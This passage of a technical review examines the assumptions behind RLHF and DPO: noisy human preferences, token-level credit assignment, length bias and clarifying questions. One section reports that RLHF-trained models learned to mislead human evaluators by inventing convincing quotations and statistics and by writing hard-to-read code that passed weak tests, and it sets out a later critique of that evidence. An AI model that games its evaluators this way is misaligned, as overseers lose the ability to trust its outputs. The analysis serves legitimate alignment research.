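Each kind calls for a different remedy. Developers can discard non-attitudes and fix a confusing task. For constructed preferences, they can ask more specific questions, such as separate ones about accuracy and tone. Only settled preferences fit premise 1 without qualification.

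Asking people twice exposes many of these problems, but it misses artefacts that arise when raters interpret the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can give the same answers every time, so a developer will mistake their different interpretations for a disagreement about the responses.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

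Most preference datasets never show a person the same response twice, but PRISM contains some repeats. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, saw up to four answers from different models, and scored each one by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers to each new message. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this way of scoring is demanding and adds noise to each person's ratings.

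Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in PRISM in which one person had scored nearly the same thing twice. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. They then kept only the pairs with exactly the same prompt, response and model, which left 44 with an average gap of 35 points. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four (9%) as artefacts and one (2%) as a real but unsettled view.

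These are shares of the 44 pairs selected because the scores disagreed, so they don't mean that 57% of all PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They classed all 18 pairs involving a greeting or a thank-you as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about such messages.

Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time, because after the opening message PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model together, and a model can easily write the same short reply twice. In four of the nine cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print, one of the scores is exactly 50, the middle of the scale. Those participants may have scored one copy and hardly touched the slider for the other, which would make these cases artefacts of the interface.

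In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Three pairs of prompts make the same request in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points about 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help in running a nuclear reactor dangerously and 0 to a reworded version. These differences are good evidence that people construct preferences as they answer, in Slovic's sense, though they come from only three pairs.

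Ghafouri and colleagues also estimated how much inconsistent annotators affect a group's verdict. They compared how widely each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how widely they varied within random groups of prompts that the same person had scored. Then they simulated five-person panels that decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent annotators flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

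That figure is probably too high because it seems to add two separate results. In the paper's appendix, the verdict flipped on 17 of 150 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If the figure does add the two, removing the less consistent annotators would flip about 11% of the verdicts. Panels drawn from a random half of the annotators would also flip some verdicts.

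The measure of consistency is also questionable, because it compares a person's ratings of different questions rather than repeated ratings of the same one. Someone who considers one privacy question dangerous and another harmless counts as less consistent than someone who rates both 90 for harm. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient. But lenient people may instead draw finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators by this measure would improve a reward model.

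### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a more direct test. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used remembered facts about the participant, and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs in which they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) for those in which they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the "much better" pairs to train and test their reward model.

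The sample is very small, with 75 judgements from ten people. Even if the judgements were independent, which they are not, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changed judgements may have become ties rather than reversals.

Different people sometimes agree with one another more than these ten agreed with themselves. In *TaP* (2025), annotators compared 300 pairs of responses from two language models, and agreement between them was close to 80%. Ouyang and colleagues reported about 73% among their labelers. This is probably because the tasks differ. Most people can tell that an answer is wrong or badly written, but few have thought about how much an assistant should use what it remembers about them.

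### When an unstable choice is still useful

A defender of premise 1 can reply that individual choices needn't be reliable. A person who picks response A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and training can use that preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences.

The usual way to formalise the reply is to assume that people pick the better response more often when the difference in utility, *u*, is larger:

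$$p(\text{choose } y_1) = \sigma\big(\lambda\,(u_1 - u_2)\big)$$

Choice sharpness, λ, measures how reliably a person's choices follow a difference in utility. At λ = 0 the person chooses at random, and when λ is large the person almost always picks the better response. With λ = 7 and utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the person picks the better response 80% of the time.

Suppose this person judges the pair twice, independently. The two choices match if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So, ignoring ties, people who pick the response they favour four times out of five should agree with themselves 68% of the time. The majority of five such choices would be right 94% of the time.

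Non-attitudes can also be fairly harmless. Suppose half the people who judge a pair have no view and choose at random, while 80% of the others pick the better response. The better response then gets 65% of the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted difference in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. The ranking is still correct, but the policy moves less for a given KL penalty.

Collecting more comparisons won't stop a reward model from learning the wrong preference if people without a view all choose in the same way. Suppose the shorter of two responses is better, and half of the people comparing them have a view. If 80% of those with a view pick the shorter response but everyone without a view picks the longer one, the longer response gets 60% of the choices, and the reward model will learn to prefer it.

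The weak-signal reply therefore holds when people lean at least slightly towards the better response and their errors don't depend on features of the responses. Pooled judgements are often very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split the human judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The reliability was 0.975 for labelled ads and 0.966 for unlabelled ones, where 1 is perfect. These figures show that another sample of similar people would give nearly the same result, but that result could still reflect a shared habit, such as picking longer answers, which would be equally reproducible.

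Developers can give each annotator a separate λ, so that careless annotators count for less. This doesn't correct for habits that nearly everyone shares, such as preferring the response on the left. Randomising the order of responses turns that preference into random noise. Developers can also offer a "cannot judge" option and repeat some items to check consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would cost $250.

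### When raters cannot see what matters

When a rater prefers correct answers, their choices show only which answers look correct to them. A rater who believes a false but persuasive answer will probably believe it again three days later, so repeating the question is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with small models from 2023. The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, using two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Then 35 evaluators, given the passage, had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. In a separate programming task, ten students had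 ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

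The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. On the reading questions, they invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted themselves less. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests the students thought of. Researchers often cited the paper as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on this interpretation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the training program had cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, and about 87% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage. The language model therefore had little chance to become more accurate, but it could still become more persuasive. When they reran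 the original training, the language model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer Llama model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they used the new model but left out the same text as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

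Wen's team replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, arguing that many developers shorten texts in training and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The point about raters is a fair defence of the weak reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model in training should have to answer questions about a passage it can't read.

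The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They are better evidence of what happens when the training process has no way to distinguish true answers from persuasive ones. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. Raters who lack the time or knowledge to check an answer have a similar difficulty telling whether it is true or only persuasive, and premise 1 is least likely to hold for their comparisons. They may also approve flawed answers because these are confident, long or sycophantic, meaning that they flatter or agree with the rater.

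### Whether preferences are the right target

Even if developers could collect only settled preferences from raters who had checked everything, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still object to making those preferences the target of alignment. They argue against each of the four preferentist theses.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the view that people behave roughly as if maximising a utility function. They argue that human errors are systematic, so random noise around such a function describes them poorly. Choices alone also can't show which errors a person makes, because the same behaviour fits both someone who pursues their preferences imperfectly and someone with opposite preferences who consistently acts against them.

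They also argue that some options are incomparable. Someone may have to choose between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom, and find neither option better. This differs from indifference, because a slightly higher income in one country would decide the choice for someone who was indifferent, but might not decide it here. A reward model can't represent this difference because it gives each option a number, and if two options have equal numbers, any small improvement to one makes it better.

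Finally, a preference does not show the reasons behind it. Two people may prefer the same summary, one because it is accurate and the other because it is short, and then disagree about the next one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling how people evaluate options by standards such as honesty or kindness, and how they weigh those evaluations against each other.

The best reply uses a concession in their own paper. They write that people are usually willing to trade off their values within a particular context, and that a utility function can then describe people's preferences. Choosing between two answers to an everyday request is normally such a context. The reply is weaker for a request such as advice on whether to emigrate, where forcing raters to choose may record a preference they don't have.

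Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid being exploited. The risk of exploitation is the usual argument for the thesis that being rational means maximising expected utility. For example, an agent that prefers A+ to A but can't compare either with B might trade A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that expected utility theory doesn't explain which preferences are acceptable.

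A defender of preference training can accept all of this, because the standard argument requires a reward that ranks responses to a given prompt, not a theory of how every rational agent must behave.

One objection to aligning a system with a person by satisfying that person's preferences is that preferences change and vary with context, so it is unclear which ones the system should satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. This would help with the traveller in Madrid, because a good assistant mentions a tight connection even to someone who prefers a short answer.

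But developers would still have to learn from people what a good assistant does. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Their answers may also depend on whether the principle is worded as "AI should be honest" or "AI should not deceive users". Standards, like preferences, can therefore be non-attitudes or constructed on the spot. Comparisons may be a good way to learn standards if developers ask raters which response a good assistant would give instead of which one they like.

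Preferentists hold that aligning a system with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the combined preferences may not match people's welfare or what they would accept as fair, so they favour negotiated standards. A preferentist can reply that people will disagree about standards too, and that any procedure for reaching agreement has to give each person's view some weight. Negotiation therefore still requires combining people's views, but it doesn't follow that adding up preferences is a fair way to do so.

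## One judgement on a response made of many word choices

Premise 2 of the standard argument is that one score for a whole response is enough to teach the model each word choice. Describing writing as a series of decisions helps test this premise. At each step, the state is the prompt and the response so far, and the model's action is to add one token. The action fully determines the next state, since adding "direct" to "Fly" always gives "Fly direct". A judgement, either a reward model's score or a person's choice, comes only after the end token.

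Suppose a traveller has a meeting in Oslo on 12 June and compares two plans:

- Fly on 12 June and take the train
- Fly on 21 June and take the train

The traveller picks the first. If each word is one token and each plan has an end token, training has to adjust the probabilities of 18 tokens based on this one choice. The traveller chose that plan only because of its dates, but the record doesn't include that reason. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. An early error also changes the text that every later word depends on. *TokenRatio* (2026) points out that small mistakes can therefore cascade through a long response even while the whole-response objective improves. The same problem arises between the turns of a conversation, where one bad question can spoil a later answer.

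### Why a token's log-ratio equals its advantage

The reward comes at the end, but an unfinished response already has a value. Let V(s) be the most a policy can expect from state *s* onwards, counting the final reward and subtracting the KL penalty still to come. If token *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, choosing it is worth

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$$

Here r(s,a) is zero for every token except the last, which receives the reward for the whole response, and V is zero once the response has ended. Choosing a token is now a small version of the problem solved earlier for whole responses, with Q in place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

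$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, meaning how much better things look after the token than before it. In the sum over a whole response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

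$$\sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

where y_{<t} is the response before token *t*. V(x) equals β log Z(x), so it cancels in a comparison just as Z(x) did in the derivation of DPO. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, used this result to reinterpret DPO. Its inventors had derived it by treating a whole response as a single action, yet a policy that reaches the optimum also contains a score for every token.

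Suppose, for example, that the first Oslo plan has a reward of 2, the second has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The reference model opens with "Fly" half the time and otherwise gives a useless reply with a reward of 0. After "Fly on" it is equally likely to write "12" or "21", and it writes each remaining word with probability 1.

| Token | Value before it | Value after it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
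| "Fly" | 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.48 |
| "12" | 1.43 | 2.00 | 0.57 |
| "21" | 1.43 | 0.00 | −1.43 |
| Any other word in the plans | – | no change | 0 |

In this ideal case, a judgement on the whole plan is enough to assign the blame to the right word choices. The optimal policy raises the probability of "12" from 0.50 to 0.88, and log(0.88/0.50) is indeed 0.57. The advantages in the first plan add up to 1.05, which is its reward of 2 minus the starting value of 0.95, and those in the second add up to −0.95.

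### Shared openings and repeated words

The DPO margin *h* is the sum of the chosen response's log-ratios minus the sum of the rejected one's. "Fly" and "on" follow the same text in both plans, so their log-ratios are equal and cancel, which means DPO neither rewards nor punishes a shared opening.

The words after the date are also identical, but their probabilities don't cancel. "Train" follows "12 June" in the first plan and "21 June" in the second, and the model gives it a separate probability in each case. DPO raises the first probability and lowers the second, although the train was good advice in both plans. These changes partly offset each other because they act on the same network in similar contexts. They offset each other less in most real pairs, since two sampled answers usually diverge within a few words and then express even the same correct facts differently. Dutulescu, Ruseti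 and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, note that a rejected answer may contain valid facts and correct calculations, and that DPO lowers the probability of all of them.

The harm is smaller for words to which the model already gives a high probability. The push on a token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability, so a token at 0.99 gets a fiftieth of the push on a token at 0.5. The probabilities of words in formulaic phrases therefore change little, while those of correct but less predictable words, such as a number in a calculation, change more.

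Sampling fresh responses during training helps avoid changing the probabilities of words that didn't affect the score. Suppose that after "21 June and take the", the policy writes "train" half the time and "bus" half the time, and that both plans get the same bad score because of the date. Training pushes both words down equally, and since probabilities must add up to 1, neither changes on average. A stored comparison contains only "train", so DPO lowers "train" in favour of "bus" each time it trains on that record. If a method samples only a few fresh responses, however, the pushes on irrelevant words cancel only roughly. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) proposes redistributing it according to how far each token's update would raise the reward model's score. For PPO, *S2T-RLHF* (2026)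 divides the reward among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence.

### What limited data leaves open

The derivation assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses start from the same prompt and run to their end, and that the policy has reached the optimum. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. The DPO loss for the Oslo pair depends only on *h*, and a policy can reach the same *h* by making "21" less likely or by making "train" less likely after "21 June". Distinguishing the two requires other comparisons that change the date or the transport but not both. Rafailov and colleagues accept that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

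Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) acknowledge in *Se-DPO* that whole-response judgements also cannot determine a unique reward for each token. A developer could give the 2 points to the end token or to "12" without changing any response's total or the optimal policy. The log-ratio is one consistent way to divide the total, but how good that division is depends on the policy used to compute it.

Evidence on what DPO learns about individual tokens is limited. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management position. The trained model's scores dropped at the errors and hardly changed elsewhere. This result is encouraging, but it is a hand-picked example with no measured error rate.

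Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, found examples of the opposite. Their DPO-trained model gave a positive score to a wrong count of dogs in a riddle, and to a word in capitals where the prompt asked for only an initial capital. They also found no benchmark of token scores, so nobody knows which kind of example is typical.

Studies of whole responses give some reason to doubt the way DPO divides reward among tokens. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared DPO-style rewards with those of a separate reward model trained on the same data with the same loss. The DPO-style rewards relied more on surface wording and often generalised worse, including on data like the training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also found them consistently less accurate, in models of 2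 to 7 billion parameters. If the total reward for a response depends too much on surface wording, its division among tokens probably does too.

### Length bias

DPO's reward for a response is a sum over its tokens, so it depends on length. If the average log-ratio is 0.01 per token, a 100-token response totals 1.0 and a 200-token response totals 2.0. If the longer response is the chosen one, *h* is 1.0, even though the policy favours the two equally per token. Training can therefore lower the loss by making every token of long chosen responses slightly more likely, whatever those tokens contribute.

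The effect reverses when the log-ratios are negative, which is common. Rafailov and colleagues show that responses drawn from the reference model have an average log-ratio of −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before running DPO. This makes those responses typical of the reference model, and their log-ratios tend to fall during training, which accounts for some of the likelihood displacement described earlier. With a log-ratio of −0.01 per token, the longer response scores −2.0 and the shorter one −1.0. A long chosen response therefore looks worse than it is, and DPO gives the pair extra weight. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also finds that DPO is most sensitive to pairs whose responses differ greatly in length.

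*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) considers this a flaw of DPO alone, since an ordinary reward model outputs one number regardless of the response's length. The paper proposes SamPO, which samples the same number of token terms from both responses. In the example, it would use 100 of the longer response's 200 terms, reducing the expected total to 1.0. SamPO made answers significantly less wordy in three models. SimPO solves the same problem by averaging over tokens. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another approach, which adds explicit length limits to the training prompts so that the model learns to write to a requested length.

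These changes to the formula don't affect the labels. If people choose the longer of two equally good responses, as Raheja and Pochhi report, a model trained with a perfectly length-neutral loss will still learn to write long responses.

### Giving tokens different weights

Many researchers have tried to improve credit assignment by giving each token its own weight in the DPO loss. Their methods differ mainly in where the weights come from.

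*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs DPO once and uses the resulting log-ratios as token scores for a second run. A chosen token with a score of *q* gets the weight 1 + αq, and a rejected token gets 1 − αq, where α is a small constant. A good word in a rejected response therefore still gets a penalty, but a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues argue that scores become outdated because the tokens that matter change during training. In one run, only 34% of the tokens with the highest weights early on were still in the top fifth at the end. Their method, Se-DPO, recalculates the weights at every step from the current log-ratios and from how uncertain the reference model was at each position.

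Zhou and colleagues score tokens by prompting the reference model to rewrite a response, first to make it better and then to make it worse, and comparing how probable each original token is under the two instructions. Their method, T-REG, keeps the DPO loss and adds a term that favours high-scoring tokens. SePO, from *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is the most drastic of these methods. It uses a small DPO-trained model to score the tokens and then trains on only 30% of them.

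The table gives the percentage of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant's answers that a language model judged better than those of an older GPT-4 model on two chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 is the 805-question test used earlier to compare SimPO with DPO, but the scores here are not corrected for length. Arena-Hard has 500 harder questions. The SePO figures come from a rerun by Zhou and colleagues.

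| Method | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, this method | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGDPO | 40.8 | 42.5 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| Se-DPO | 40.8 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 43.3 |
| Se-DPO, weights frozen early | 40.8 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 38.3 |
| T-REG | 46.0 | 51.1 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
| SePO | 46.0 | 45.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 |

Most of the methods beat DPO, but the two DPO baselines on AlpacaEval 2 differ by 5 points, more than TGDPO gained there, even though the teams used the same starting model and similar data. T-REG still raised the score from 47.0 to 50.8 with the length correction, so longer responses don't fully explain its gain. But SimPO, which uses no token scores, reached 52.5 on the corrected measure in the same experiment, though it did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard. On a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, T-REG beat DPO by between 1 and 2 points on Arena-Hard and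 on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, but scored half a point lower than DPO without the correction.

Some results got worse. On MT-Bench, a smaller test scored out of ten, the same Llama model scored 7.9 before preference training and 8.2 after DPO, but only 7.9 after TGDPO and 6.9 after Se-DPO. Yang and colleagues reported that SePO beat DPO on both chat benchmarks with five older models, but it did less well in mathematics and coding. They suspect that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning. SePO also depends heavily on good token scores. When the scoring model had seen less than 40% of the preference data, training left the smallest of three assistants worse than before. For the largest, the threshold was 70%.

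The clearest evidence that DPO's treatment of rejected tokens does damage comes from Dutulescu and colleagues, who used benchmarks with correct answers instead of a judge's opinion. Their method, GAW-PO, reduces the penalty on a rejected token if lowering its probability would change the network in a direction that also makes chosen responses less likely. Across 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model averaged 39.9 before preference training, 41.0 after DPO and 42.0 after GAW-PO. Two tests accounted for nearly three quarters of the net gain. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the model scored 29.8 after GAW-PO, compared with 33.3 after DPO and 31.5 before preference training. Of three rival token-weighting methods, only one beat plain DPO on average.

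The difference was much larger with a weak KL penalty. At β = 0.002, DPO lost almost all its performance, while GAW-PO averaged 47.8, more than DPO achieved at any β. Part of this might be because GAW-PO's weights, which range from 0.27 to 0.73, reduce every word's penalty. But random or uniform weights with the same average did worse. So DPO seems to fail under a weak KL penalty partly because it penalizes sound words in rejected responses. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, though developers can reuse them.

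### Judging steps instead of whole responses

Developers can collect more precise judgements instead of inferring which token was at fault. Step-DPO, which Dutulescu and colleagues describe, finds the first wrong step in a solution, keeps the correct steps before it, and compares a correct continuation with the wrong one. For the Oslo plans, it would keep "Fly on" fixed and compare what follows, so everything before the error cancels exactly. The drawback is that a person or a strong model has to locate the error, and the model has to generate new continuations from that point.

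A process reward model applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by scoring each step of a solution, either alongside the final answer or instead of it. Zhou and colleagues note that step-level rewards are widely used in mathematics and coding, where a step is easy to mark off and usually right or wrong. In a letter of condolence, a step is hard to define, and people may not be able to judge one paragraph without the rest.

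Even in mathematics, judging each step may not be necessary. DeepSeek R1 learned to produce long chains of reasoning largely from checks on its final answers. Checking an answer with a program took little compute, so the model could make a great many attempts, and useful steps appeared more often in the successful ones. Preference data rarely provide that much repetition. For premise 2, the number and variety of judged responses therefore matter at least as much as how small a part of a response each judgement covers.

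### Using token scores while writing

A developer can also leave the trained policy unchanged and use its token scores to choose words during generation. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) does this because a DPO-trained model keeps some of the reference model's tendencies. Suppose DPO raises the probability of "12" from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of "21" from 0.7 to 0.5. A program that always takes the most probable token will still write "21". Alignment-aware decoding instead picks the token whose probability has grown by the largest factor, which is "12". It considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the top one, to exclude flukes such as a nonsense token that has risen from 0.0001 to 0.001.

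In a study of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, human raters preferred the resulting answers to the DPO model's most probable ones 58.7% of the time. With a model of the same size trained on the same dataset, GPT-4 preferred them 76% of the time, so automatic judges may exaggerate the benefit. The method requires running two models on every token, and it gave mixed results with models trained by PPO.

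Searching more widely for high-scoring text also has limits. Rafailov and colleagues had a DPO model keep several candidate continuations at once and return the most probable complete answer. With five candidates, GPT-4 judged the model's summaries better than the human-preferred ones 10 to 15% more often. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and won less often, as happens when a policy over-optimises a learned reward.

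## Preferred answers and good decisions: where user intent is missed

Even a method that credited every token correctly would teach the model to write whichever response raters chose. Premise 3 of the standard argument is that this response also serves the user's purpose. This is usually true for a factual question with one short answer, but it is less certain when a task takes several steps, when users leave out things that matter to them, or when the consequences come later, as they did for the traveller in Madrid.

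### What a question is worth

Suppose that 60% of the users who ask an assistant to book a flight to London want the cheapest flight, and 40% want the one that lands closest to the city centre. Booking the right flight has a utility of 1, and booking the wrong one has a utility of 0. If the assistant books the cheapest flight without asking, the expected utility is 0.6. If it first asks which matters more, it always books the right flight, but the question takes the user's time and patience, which reduces the utility by 0.1 to 0.9.

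More generally, asking is better when

$$q - c > p$$

where *p* is the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, *c* is the cost of the question, and *q* is the chance that the assistant gets it right after hearing the reply. If 95% of users wanted the cheapest flight, the assistant should book it without asking, since 0.9 is less than 0.95.

In a standard preference dataset, a rater compares only the next message. One option looks finished and the other leaves the work undone, and the rater never sees the booking that the question would have led to. Suppose 70% of raters pick the immediate booking. The Bradley–Terry model then gives it a reward 0.85 higher than the question's. If the reference model asks half the time, the optimum derived earlier for RLHF and DPO looks like this:

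| | Reference | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests on which the model asks | 50% | 16% | 0.02% |
| Average fitted reward | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Average utility for users | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The model learns not to ask, and its users do worse as its reward rises.

Letting raters see the whole conversation helps, but how developers combine the ratings also matters. A user who wanted the cheapest flight gets a value of 1 from an immediate booking and 0.9 if the assistant asks a question first, so this user still prefers the immediate booking. A simple vote among users would favour it by 60 to 40, even though the other 40% lose far more from it than the 60% gain.

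Models seem to ask few clarifying questions. In *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model each asked for clarification only about 16% of the time when given ambiguous questions. The evidence that preference training causes this is weaker. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites earlier research that found only a correlation between RLHF and fewer follow-up questions. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that the cause is the practice of rating one message at a time.

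### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy on short factual questions, many of which had several valid readings. For each reading, they simulated a user who answered the model's clarifying question, then let the model give its final answer. They scored a response by the share of simulated users who got the answer they expected. In the flight example, the question would score 1.0 and the immediate booking 0.6. Ties went to the direct answer, which discouraged needless questions. Across three base models, training on these labels improved a combined measure of correct and complete answers by 4 to 5% over training on standard labels.

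Wu and colleagues extended the idea to longer tasks with a system called CollabLLM. They score a message *m* by what tends to happen after it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(t, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here *t* is the conversation so far, *g* is the user's goal, and *f* is a possible continuation. To estimate the average, a second language model plays a user with goal *g* and replies to the message. The two models continue for a few turns, and the program scores the whole conversation. The score *R*\* is a measure of task success, such as whether the final code passes its tests, plus a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. The penalty is included because users have to read and write the text. The program repeats this for several candidate messages, and DPO or PPO trains the model towards the higher-scoring ones.

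One of their cases shows how this reward can differ from a rating of the next message. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One response gave code that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about the user's needs first. A helpfulness judge preferred the code because it looked more complete. Both responses scored zero for correctness, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The multi-turn reward was much higher for the question, because it led to a correct function later.

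In simulated conversations, the trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original model when instructed to ask questions. On document editing, rewards that accounted for later turns also worked better than rewards for the immediate response, including one that used the same mix of task success, length and engagement. Only the reward's horizon changed in that last comparison, so it is better evidence of premise 3's weakness than a correlation.

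Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. 57% of its users rated their document at least 9 out of 10, against 39% for the original. People gave these ratings after finishing the task, so the ratings are closer to the user's purpose than a rating of one message. But they still measure how good the document seemed to its author, and the researchers didn't check whether the personal statements impressed other readers.

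CollabLLM also asked for clarification too often. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions mentioned above, but it failed to answer 28% of the unambiguous questions directly, up from 10% for the original model. Some of its gain on ambiguous questions therefore came from asking more often in general. One participant complained of having to repeat information.

### How realistic the simulated user has to be

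These rewards depend on the simulated user. A language model told to play a user tends to write clear, cooperative messages, whereas real users leave things out, change direction and get annoyed. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulators and keeping everything else fixed. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages people had written to ChatGPT models.

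In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no detectable gain. The assistant trained with the realistic simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

The first of these assistants had overfitted to its simulator. Its average score with the role-playing user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 during training, but with the realistic simulated user it scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained on realistic users. This resembles over-optimisation of a reward model, except that the flawed part is the simulated user. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

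The result seems to conflict with CollabLLM's, since Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing simulator and found gains with real people, but the two teams measured different things. Wu's participants worked with one assistant throughout and rated the experience. Suh's participants chose between two side-by-side responses at every turn and continued from the one they chose. They were again judging the next message, which may undervalue a question. The rewards and starting models also differed.

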